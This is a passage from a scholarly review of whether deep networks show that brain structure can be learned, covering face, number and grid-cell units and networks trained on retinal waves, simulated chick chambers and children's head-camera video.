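A network's design can also produce selective units without training. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They matched the categories for brightness, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other category. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer (about 0.58%) met this standard, while the first layer had almost none.

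Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights of a trained AlexNet in an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*. This destroyed the weights' arrangement but kept their overall distribution, which training had shaped. Baek and colleagues later removed this influence of training by drawing new random weights. They still found face units when they varied the spread of the weights from 5% to 200% of the usual value.

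It is less clear what these units detect. They responded less to scrambled faces and to altered pictures that kept a face's texture but not its layout, so they were not responding only to eyes or skin. They also responded more to faces than to other images in four new sets of pictures, and more to upright faces than to inverted ones. A simple classifier that Baek and colleagues trained on the responses of 465 face units detected faces about as well as one that used the whole layer.

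But these networks also had units selective for categories other than faces. In the sample with 465 face units, 772 units were selective for horns. When Baek and colleagues tested 1,000 categories from ImageNet, they found selective units for 39 of them, including a garden flower called gazania. A category tended to have more selective units when its pictures produced activity in the last layer that was similar from one picture to the next, with a correlation of 0.59. The units may therefore respond to a coarse arrangement of light and dark that most pictures in a category share. Such a unit could help detect faces, but it might respond just as strongly to a round object with dark spots in the right places. None of the comparison categories tested this directly.

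Random weights produce some kinds of selectivity better than others. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for units that responded most strongly to pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures. Selectivity was low in a network with random weights. A network trained to recognise objects had more of these selective units from its fifth layer onwards, and switching them off made it worse at classifying pictures by emotion. Unpleasant pictures have no common outline, which may be why random weights were not enough.

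### Number units without training

Gwangsu Kim, Se-Bum Paik and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Baek, reported in 2021 that number-selective units also appear without training. They shuffled the weights of a trained AlexNet and showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots. Some units responded most to a particular number of dots, and less as the number got further from it.

Kim and colleagues traced this tuning to units whose activity only rises or only falls as dots are added. A later unit that combines the two kinds can respond most strongly to a number in between. Suppose one input has activity of 0, 6 and 8 for 1, 8 and 30 dots, and another has activity of 8, 6 and 0. Their sums are 8, 12 and 8, so a unit that adds them responds most strongly to 8 dots.

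Number is hard to separate from other visual quantities. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, describe a dispute about whether people have a specialised system for number or estimate it from quantities such as area and density. Kim and colleagues used several sets of patterns to control for such cues, including one that kept the total area of the dots constant. But if n round dots of equal size have a fixed total area A, their edges have a total length of 2√(πAn), which grows with n. A unit that responds to the amount of edge could therefore appear to respond to number in that set. Such a unit could still be useful for judging number, but it would be a weaker candidate for an abstract number sense.

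### Why both sides can use these results

KAIST, the South Korean university where both studies were done, described the number result as evidence that innate cognitive functions can emerge "even in the complete absence of learning". The result fits a nativist account because it shows that useful selectivity can come before experience. An animal with such units would have a head start in finding faces or comparing quantities, and evolution could then preserve or strengthen the units.

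The result gives less support to nativists who believe that humans evolved a system specifically for faces. No one designed AlexNet to have face units, and the same random connections also produced units selective for horns and flowers. By Laurence and Margolis's definition, this starting structure is innate but not domain-specific. A few face-selective neurons in a newborn would therefore be weak evidence for a specialised face system.

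Baek and colleagues suggest that face selectivity may need no genetic programme beyond the one that produces random connections, but that genes probably explain why face neurons are in the same place in everyone. When they trained their networks, face units became less selective if the pictures contained no recognisable faces, and more selective if the training included a category for faces. A similar loss could explain why monkeys raised without seeing faces lacked face patches.

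### Grid cells and path integration

The most thorough dispute about hidden assumptions concerns grid cells, which are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of a set of places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Different modules have different spacings.

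*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews strong evidence that grid cells help with path integration, which is keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. For example, mice with disrupted grid cells were worse at tasks that require it. This evidence raised the possibility that any system trained to path integrate would develop grid cells without an innate plan.

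In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks, whose units feed their activity back into the network at the next moment, and found lattice-like responses, though many were square. The same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues offered a mathematical account of why training produces such patterns.

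In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how general the result was. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track a simulated animal in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, learning algorithm, output format and other settings. Most learned to path integrate, with an error below 10 centimetres. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network counted as a possible success if just one unit had a high enough grid score, and the search concentrated on settings similar to those that had worked before.

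The decisive choice was the readout, the format in which the network had to report its position. Grid cells did not appear when the network reported coordinates, or when each output unit responded in a simple bump around one location. They appeared when each bump had a ring of inhibition around it. The target is then a difference of two Gaussian curves,

f(d) = α_E exp(−d²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−d²/2σ_I²),

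where d is the distance from the centre of the bump, α_E and σ_E are the height and width of the bump, and α_I and σ_I are those of the inhibition.

The ring matters because it favours patterns that repeat at a particular spacing. Along one dimension, the strength of spatial frequency k in this target is proportional to

α_Eσ_E exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_Iσ_I exp(−σ_I²k²/2).

The table compares a simple bump (α_E = σ_E = 1) with the same bump when the inhibition is half as high and twice as wide.

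| Spatial frequency k | Simple bump | Bump with inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The simple bump is strongest at k = 0, which means no repetition. The other target is strongest near k = 0.96, which means a pattern that repeats every 2π/0.96 ≈ 6.5 units. Doubling all the widths would double this spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same dependence in trained networks, where the programmer's choice of target width determined the grid spacing.

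Even with the right kind of target, networks often failed to develop grid cells. The earlier papers described the target as a difference of Gaussians, but their code used a variant called a difference of softmaxes, which produced grids more often. Schaeffer and colleagues searched the range of ordinary differences of Gaussians that theory predicted would work. Only one run in 1,086 did as well as the variant, and two runs that differed from that run only in their random starting point did poorly. When they made the targets more like real place cells, the hippocampal neurons that the readout was meant to represent, the networks tracked position just as accurately but developed no grid cells. When grid cells did appear, they formed only one module, whereas an animal has several.

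*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) had already described a similar sensitivity, despite its title. It reports that hexagonal grids appeared in one navigation network only with a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each weight change.

### The reply and what remains of the claim

Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied that their theory already explained when grids would appear. They objected to the suggestion that they had tuned their networks without saying so. They reported that grids were robust to changes in the target's width, and that simple bumps could, with suitable settings, produce lattices. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues continued to argue that networks trained to path integrate develop hexagonal grids if their units cannot have negative activity. They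 added that trained networks fitted recordings from neurons better than hand-designed models did.

In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered that they objected to the choice of target, not to tuning as such. Sorscher's group had tested widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, but grids still disappeared in larger networks when the range was 8 to 20 centimetres. The new code for simple bumps used a different architecture and switched off half the units in one layer at random during training. It produced square lattices, which vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues switched off fewer units or none, although the networks could still path integrate. Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that a network with no information about movement could develop grids if it had the special target.

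Dorrell and Whittington do not think that sensitivity to settings is fatal, because the brain could use the settings that work. They see a more serious problem in the target, since researchers have not observed place cells with the required ring of inhibition. They also explain that without path integration, models based on such targets produce two groups of lattices, rotated 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration aligns the two groups, as in a real module.

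Grid cells appear to be a good solution when a system must path integrate, represent position precisely and obey biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates. Two models that include all three requirements, and measure precision in a suitable way, produce several grid-cell modules. No model yet reproduces every main feature of the grid system. In some standard recurrent networks, units tuned to stripes do the path integration, and the network can still track position without its grid cells.

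The original claim that path integration alone generically produces grid cells is therefore wrong. One can still defend the narrower claim that path integration, combined with other constraints, helps explain how grid cells are organised. An empiricist could regard those constraints as general-purpose, but would have to show that a brain can acquire or enforce them without a built-in plan for grid cells.

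### A modeller's search as a source of structure

A modeller who already knows what the brain looks like can adjust a network until it matches. Suppose 1% of possible settings produce a pattern by chance. Someone who tries 300 independent settings has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of finding at least one that produces it. If the paper describes only that network, readers will think the pattern follows from the task.

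The search then produces part of the result that the paper attributes to learning. Like natural selection, it keeps starting conditions that lead to a useful result, but the modeller may be selecting for resemblance to the brain instead of success at the task. A nativist could reasonably treat the selected settings as candidates for what evolution built in. Whether they support nativism depends on how specific they are. A target designed to produce hexagonal lattices is much more specific than a general limit on activity.

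A result found by searching is more convincing when one choice explains several features, as the weight of Margalit and colleagues' spatial loss did, or predicts something that researchers then find in the brain.

### Varying size, training and images separately

Published networks usually differ in many ways at once, so comparing them is a poor way to find out which choices matter. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, that differed in size, amount of training and type of training images. They used the networks' activity to predict people's brain responses to photographs, measured with fMRI and magnetoencephalography.

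In the largest network, training raised the average correlation between predicted and actual fMRI responses from 0.03 to 0.09. The correlation reached half its final value after about 2% of training, or 800 million images. Predictions for early visual areas improved sooner than those for the prefrontal cortex. In a separate comparison of four smaller networks, increasing the number of weights from 21 million to 1.1 billion raised the final correlation from 0.096 to 0.107.

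Raugel and colleagues tested the effect of image type by training three networks of the same size on 10 million images each. One set contained ordinary photographs, another satellite images and the third microscope images of cells. All three kinds of training made the networks more similar to the brain, but ordinary photographs had the largest effect, even in V1. Some of what a visual system needs can therefore be learned from almost any structured images. Ordinary photographs may have had the largest effect partly because the people in the scanner were also looking at ordinary photographs.

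Raugel and colleagues conclude that architecture gives a network potential, but that realising this potential takes data. This fits most versions of both nativism and empiricism. Training had a large effect in their experiment, but every network was a transformer with a fixed sequence of layers, so the result does not show that design matters little. They acknowledge this limit and note that they compared the networks only with adult brains.

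The size effect is also hard to interpret, because a larger network could predict neurons better without working more like a brain. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that networks can predict neurons better because their activity varies in more independent ways, which gives a regression more independent signals to combine. They measured this with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one independent direction of activity. The ratio is 4 if four directions have equal variance, and 1 if one direction has all the variance. Across several kinds of grid-cell network, a higher ratio went with better predictions of recordings from mice. They later pointed to similar findings for vision in macaques and hearing in humans.

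### What authors should report

A fair test of learnability already requires authors to describe what they built in and to test the network before training. To let readers separate the effect of training from the effect of the modeller's search, they should also report:

1. Any point at which they used brain data to make a choice, including the choice of output format and of each term in the objective.
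2. The same measurements on a suitable baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues used smoothed random noise, which can itself look somewhat like a grid.
3. How many settings and random starting points they tried, how many networks learned the task, and how many of those developed the structure.
4. Which changes made the structure disappear, and whether the network could still do the task without it.
5. Which features of the result they set themselves, as the width of the target set the spacing of the grid, and which they predicted before comparing the network with the brain.

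## Networks trained on the experience of newborns and infants

A network's training data, like its design, can undermine a test of learnability. For example, a network that develops face units from ImageNet does not show that an infant's first months of experience would be enough to produce them. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, add that when a network and an animal turn out differently, the cause could be the way they learn, the data they learned from, or both. Giving them the same experience rules out the data as the cause.

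Newborns receive a large number of images. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, estimate that an animal that learns from a new image every 100 milliseconds, and sleeps half the time, receives about 430,000 images on its first day. At that rate, it would take under three days to receive as many images as ImageNet contains, though with very little of the variety. Researchers have tried to match this sort of experience with simulated retinal waves, virtual copies of the chambers in which newborn chicks grew up, and video from head cameras worn by children.

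### Early networks trained on retinal waves

In 2008 Mark Albert, Adam Schnabel and David Field analyzed simulated retinal waves with independent component analysis, which looks for features that vary as independently of one another as possible. According to Pandey and colleagues, the resulting features responded to edges at particular tilts, as V1 neurons do. Benjamin Cappell and colleagues later got similar features by training convolutional networks on retinal waves.

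Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, used real retinal waves as well as simulated ones. They filmed about 60,000 frames of waves in four retinas from young mice. They trained a ResNet-18 to produce similar outputs for consecutive frames of the same wave and different outputs for frames from other waves. To test what the network had learned, they froze its weights, added a final layer and trained only that layer on labelled pictures.

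The networks trained on waves were better than untrained ones at recognising a picture after it had shifted sideways or up and down. They were only slightly better at naming ten kinds of thing or at recognising a picture in altered colours. Networks trained on the wave frames in shuffled order were worse than untrained ones at recognising shifted pictures. This makes sense because consecutive frames of a moving wave show much the same pattern in slightly different places. A network that learns to treat such frames alike learns to ignore small shifts.

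Ligeralde and colleagues also measured how easily a flat boundary could separate groups of pictures based on the activity in each layer. This measure rose from early to late layers for groups made of shifted copies of one picture, but for ordinary object categories it stayed near 0.1, the lowest possible value for groups of 20 pictures, in every network. Waves therefore seem to prepare a network for seeing in general without giving it any categories.

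### A transformer trained on simulated waves

Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked whether waves could produce structure beyond V1. Ligeralde and colleagues had already used time as a signal by pairing consecutive frames, although Pandey and colleagues write that earlier models learned from still images and did not use time. The 2026 study was new in using a transformer, which starts with fewer spatial assumptions than a convolutional network, and in testing the transformer's later layers.

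The transformer's objective draws together its outputs for images that occur within 300 milliseconds of one another, which means three frames, and pushes apart its outputs for other images. In the 2023 study that introduced the method, the loss for each frame was

loss = −log[(exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the similarities between the network's output for that frame and its outputs for the next two, the sum covers all the other frames in the batch, and τ is a constant, 0.5. Suppose a batch has the next two frames and four unrelated ones. If all six similarities are equal, the fraction is 2/6 and the loss is 1.10. If training raises the similarities for the next two frames to 0.9 and 0.7 and lowers the others to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.39. Nothing in this objective mentions edges, shapes or objects.

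The training data were up to 160,000 images from a retinal-wave simulator by Keith Godfrey and Nicholas Swindale, with settings that match recordings from chicks. If each image stands for 100 milliseconds, they amount to about four and a half hours of waves, which the network went through 100 times. Pandey and colleagues then looked for three features of newborn visual systems, in networks of three sizes:

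- Edges in early layers. They showed the network striped patterns at ten tilts from 0 to 90 degrees and measured how similar its responses to each pair were. They correlated these similarities with an ideal scheme in which similarity halves with every 10 degrees of difference.
- Shapes in later layers. They showed it 16 objects, made by combining four shapes with four colours, and checked whether its responses were more alike for objects of the same shape or of the same colour. A second set used realistic objects.
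- Widening receptive fields. They calculated which pixels most affected the units at the centre of each layer, and how widely those pixels spread across the image.

After training, early layers responded to tilt in an orderly way, later layers grouped objects by shape, and receptive fields widened from layer to layer. Untrained networks had none of these features, and their responses grouped objects by colour. Each effect of training grew with the number of wave images.

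In the best control, the researchers shuffled the same frames after every pass through the data, so that frames within a window no longer followed from one another. These networks ended up much like untrained ones on all three tests, so the result must depend on the smooth movement of the waves and not just on what single frames look like. Similarly, Justin and Samantha Wood reported in 2018 that newborn chicks need to see objects move smoothly to learn to recognise them from new angles.

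The shape result may have a simpler explanation. Retinal waves have no colour, so training on them does not encourage a network to represent colour, and the network might come to group objects by shape merely because it no longer represents their colour. The scrambled control is partial evidence against this, because those networks saw the same colourless images and still grouped objects by colour. But scrambling also removed nearly everything that the objective could use, so those networks may have learned too little to stop grouping objects by colour, as they did before training. Smoothly moving patterns with lasting colours would be a better control, because the network could then use either colour or shape to match frames.

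The tests are also coarse. Patterns tilted between 0 and 90 degrees cannot show whether the network has learned that tilts form a circle, in which a line at 170 degrees is only 10 degrees away from one at 0. An orderly set of similarities does not show that single units prefer particular tilts, as V1 neurons do. The later visual areas of a monkey can do far more than group 16 objects by shape. The network's units also have no positions on a sheet, so it cannot have orientation columns or patches.

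### Whether the waves make genes unnecessary

Pandey and colleagues argue that if adapting to waves is enough to reproduce the structure of newborn visual systems, "it is unnecessary to postulate a central role for genes" in organising them. This is Locke's argument from economy, but here there is direct evidence that genes do play a part.

The simulation already includes part of what genes contribute. Real retinal waves come from tissue that grows under genetic control, and the simulator stands in for that tissue, with settings based on recordings of real retinas. The researchers also fixed the transformer's patches and layers in advance. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each image patch through every layer, so it doesn't have to learn which signals come from which part of the retina. In an embryo, chemical labels guide much of the wiring that preserves this spatial layout.

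In the gene experiments, changing FGF8 or *Emx2* moves the boundaries between cortical areas. The transformer has no boundary between sight and touch, and no front or back, so it offers no alternative explanation for these shifts. Experiments that tested genes and waves together found that both contributed to the map in V1.

These objections do not undermine the narrower claim that a general-purpose learner can acquire responses to edges and outlines without seeing anything, as long as a retina produces waves and a layered network receives them. This counts against the view that genes must specify those responses one by one. It matters much less to the dispute over faces, because edges and outlines help with seeing any kind of object.

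### Chicks and networks in the same chambers

Experience after birth is harder to match, because most newborn animals need a parent and so cannot grow up in a controlled environment. Chicks can, because they walk on their first day and need no parental care. They also imprint on a conspicuous object they see early in life, becoming attached to it and staying close to it, so researchers can find out what a chick recognises by recording where it spends its time.

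In an experiment that Justin Wood published in 2013, chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers with a screen on each of two walls. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed that object, usually from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. Wood showed the unfamiliar object from the angle the chick was used to, so in most trials it matched the chick's past experience better, pixel by pixel, than the familiar object did. Even so, 87% of the chicks reliably stayed nearer the familiar object.

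Chicks gain this ability from a single object, whereas machine-learning systems typically need thousands to millions of labelled images, a contrast that Lee, Pak and Wood draw in *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021). To find out whether the difference lay in the learner or in the data, Wood's laboratory built virtual copies of the chambers in a video-game engine. In the 2023 study, Pandey and colleagues moved a simulated chick around each chamber and recorded 80,000 images of what it would have seen, equivalent to a little over two hours. They trained transformers on these images, using the objective that they later applied to retinal waves.

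The trained transformers recognised the objects from new angles at least as well as the chicks did. Untrained transformers did worst, and accuracy rose with the number of training images. Larger transformers needed no more images than smaller ones. A different kind of transformer, which learned by filling in hidden parts of a video, also matched the chicks. Convolutional networks with the time-based objective outperformed the main transformers by 7.3%, perhaps because an assumption about space is built into their design.

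The test was easier for the networks, though. To get an answer from a network, the researchers added a final layer and trained it on 11,000 labelled images of both objects. In the main test, those images covered 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. Before testing, a chick had seen only one object, from one range and without labels. In a harder version, the final layer learned from a single range, and the transformers still performed about as well as the chicks. When the researchers replaced that layer with one that learned without labels, accuracy was above chance. The experiment is good evidence that a chick's visual experience contains enough to learn features that work from many angles, but weaker evidence that a network would use those features as a chick does.

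Pak and colleagues tested behaviour directly by giving networks virtual bodies. Each network saw through a camera on its head and could move forwards, move backwards or turn. Its only rewards were internal, given by one of three algorithms when it saw things that were new or hard to predict. The researchers raised 312 networks in copies of Wood's chambers, froze their weights, and gave them the chicks' tests.

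| Measure | Chicks | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of time near the familiar object when the other screen was blank | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the machines preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like what they had seen during training. The machines also differed greatly from one another despite having the same design and surroundings, while the chicks all ended up behaving similarly.

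Poor vision may explain some of this failure, because the machines' visual systems had only two convolutional layers. The reward is probably at least as important, because the machines were rewarded for novelty, whereas chicks seek out what they already know. A nativist can point out that imprinting looks like a special-purpose system, comparable to the one that pairs tastes with sickness, and that the machines had nothing like it. An empiricist can reply that a chick could have an innate urge to stay near a familiar object and still learn everything about what that object looks like. The chick studies as a whole favour the view that generic learning can supply the visual features but something more specific directs the behaviour.

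Another result may be harder for generic learning to explain. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports that in 16 chicks in similar chambers, object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, held up against evidence to the contrary. The researchers chose grain as the chicks' food because a heap of grain does not keep its shape as a solid object does. A learner that only fits its own experience should come to expect whatever that experience contains, so it would be informative to train a network on the same views and compare it with the chicks.

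### Video from children's head cameras

A head camera can record some of what a child sees. The SAYCam collection has nearly 500 hours of video from three children, known as S, A and Y, who wore cameras for an hour or two a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. Emin Orhan, Vaibhav Gupta and Brenden Lake first trained networks on this video in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020). In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023), Orhan and Lake trained larger transformers on it and compared several sources of data.

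They trained the networks without labels, froze them and tested them on nine tasks, such as naming objects, recognising places and marking out the objects in a picture. Most tasks required a final layer trained on labelled examples. The table gives each network's average score as a percentage of the same transformer's score when trained on all of ImageNet.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
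| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5 |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
| Head-camera video from adults, 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| None (random weights) | 18.6 |

Networks learned something useful from every child's video, and the results were similar from child to child. Without any labels, the network trained on S's video also placed dogs near other dogs, and vehicles near other vehicles. It was more sensitive to the background than the ImageNet network, perhaps because a child sees most objects in the same few rooms. Another type of network, trained to complete half-hidden pictures, could continue an object's colour and rough outline but failed at details such as a dog's legs.

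Variety seems to matter more than quantity. The network trained on S's video, about 3.5 million frames at five frames a second, did no better than one trained on about 120,000 ImageNet photographs. Adding the other two children's video more than doubled the hours but raised the score by half a point. The whole collection amounts to only about 40 days of a child's waking life, so a network trained on several years of video might do considerably better.

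The children's ages limit what these networks can show about the origin of face and scene regions more than the number of hours recorded does. Infants have these regions by about two to five months of age, but the recordings start at six months, so the networks trained on experience that came too late to explain how the regions first form. Orhan and Lake also tested what a network's features could be used for, not whether it had separate units for faces or scenes.

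### Learning words from a child's view

Psychologists have often proposed that children need built-in assumptions to learn words, for example that different words have different meanings. Without them, a child who hears "ball" could connect it with the ball, its colour, the floor or the game. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simple association would be enough. The researchers took 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of S's video, which covered about 1% of the child's waking life between 6 and 25 months. They trained a network to give similar outputs for a frame and the words spoken at about the same time, and different outputs for mismatched frames and words.

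They then gave the network a word and four pictures to choose from. One test used frames of 22 things from the child's surroundings. Another used photographs the network had never seen, showing 64 kinds of object on a white background. The comparison network, CLIP, had trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet.

| Network | Child's surroundings | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video and speech | 61.6% | 34.7% |
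| Same, with frames and utterances mismatched | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with random visual features | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

On images of familiar surroundings, the child-trained network did nearly as well as CLIP, partly because CLIP did badly on ambiguous categories such as "floor" and "hand". On new objects, CLIP did far better. Comparison with the mismatched version shows that the network learned from the pairing of words and sights, so some words can be learned by association from a small part of one child's experience.

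S's parents mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, and the network mistakenly connected the word with the sand. A child can also feel their own hands and see where an adult is looking or pointing. Vong and colleagues argue that a learner can make real progress without such cues or more specialised assumptions about words, though they do not deny that children use them.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, repeated the work with all three children, using software to transcribe the speech. On a new test of 41 categories, the best networks scored 51% for S, 49% for Y and 43% for A, where guessing would give 25%. A's parents often talked to each other about things not in view, which may explain the lower score. Training on about 3.5 times as much of S's video again helped only a little, raising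 accuracy on the original 22 things from 56.9% to 63.2%.

A larger study, *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), had much less encouraging results. It used 863 hours of head-camera video from BabyView, a newer collection. The researchers first measured how closely speech matched what was in view, on a scale where 0 means that real pairs of words and images match no better than random ones. Captioned photographs scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and the infants' recordings 0.012. They then trained two types of network on similar amounts of each kind of data and tested them on nouns, adjectives and grammar in more than 3,700 trials. The networks trained on captioned photographs came close to CLIP, while those trained on the infants' recordings scored near chance.

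These results don't necessarily contradict Vong and colleagues', whose best scores were for common nouns in one child's home, because Lin and colleagues also tested rarer words and grammar. The networks' failure is more informative than most because the same kinds of network learned well from captions. A nativist could conclude that children bring something extra to word learning, but it could be general-purpose, such as a better memory for events. The recordings also leave out much of what a child uses to work out what people are talking about.

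Another weakness of many of these studies is that they rely on labels for the final layer. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) avoids this by using networks that learn from BabyView by predicting video. To extract a visual quantity, the researchers alter the network's input slightly and measure how its prediction changes, so they need no labelled examples. They trained one network on 868 hours from 34 children, another on 132 hours from a single child, and a third on 132 hours drawn at random from all the children. Comparing the last two separates the effect of variety in experience from the effect of its amount, which Orhan and Lake's comparison could not do.

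### What no network has yet been given

Children choose where to look, but networks trained on recordings cannot choose what they are shown. The recordings reflect some of the child's choices because the camera turns with the head, but it does not follow the eyes. This matters for the location of face regions, which may depend on what falls at the centre of gaze. The camera is also equally sharp across the whole picture, while an infant sees detail only near the centre of gaze, and little even there in the first months.

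The networks also lack bodies and touch. An infant who reaches for a cup learns that it is solid, has a back, and moves separately from the table, while a network has to infer all this from changes in an image. The head-camera studies include no rewards. Food, warmth and company give an infant reasons to care about some things more than others, as the monkeys raised without seeing faces came to care about hands.

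Most of these omissions make the task harder for a network, but other differences make it easier. Vong and colleagues' network received written words that were already separated, while infants have to find the words in a stream of sound. Pandey and colleagues' transformers went through the same images 100 times, while an infant lives through each moment once. It is therefore hard to say whether a network had more or less to learn from than a child, even when their hours of experience match.

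An infant's brain also changes as it learns. Its cortex is still adding and removing connections and insulating its fibres, at different times in different areas, whereas these networks have all their units and layers from the start. Elman and his co-authors counted the timing of such changes as one of the ways structure can be innate. A network that is trained on sharp images from the start, with all its layers learning at once, doesn't model this timing.
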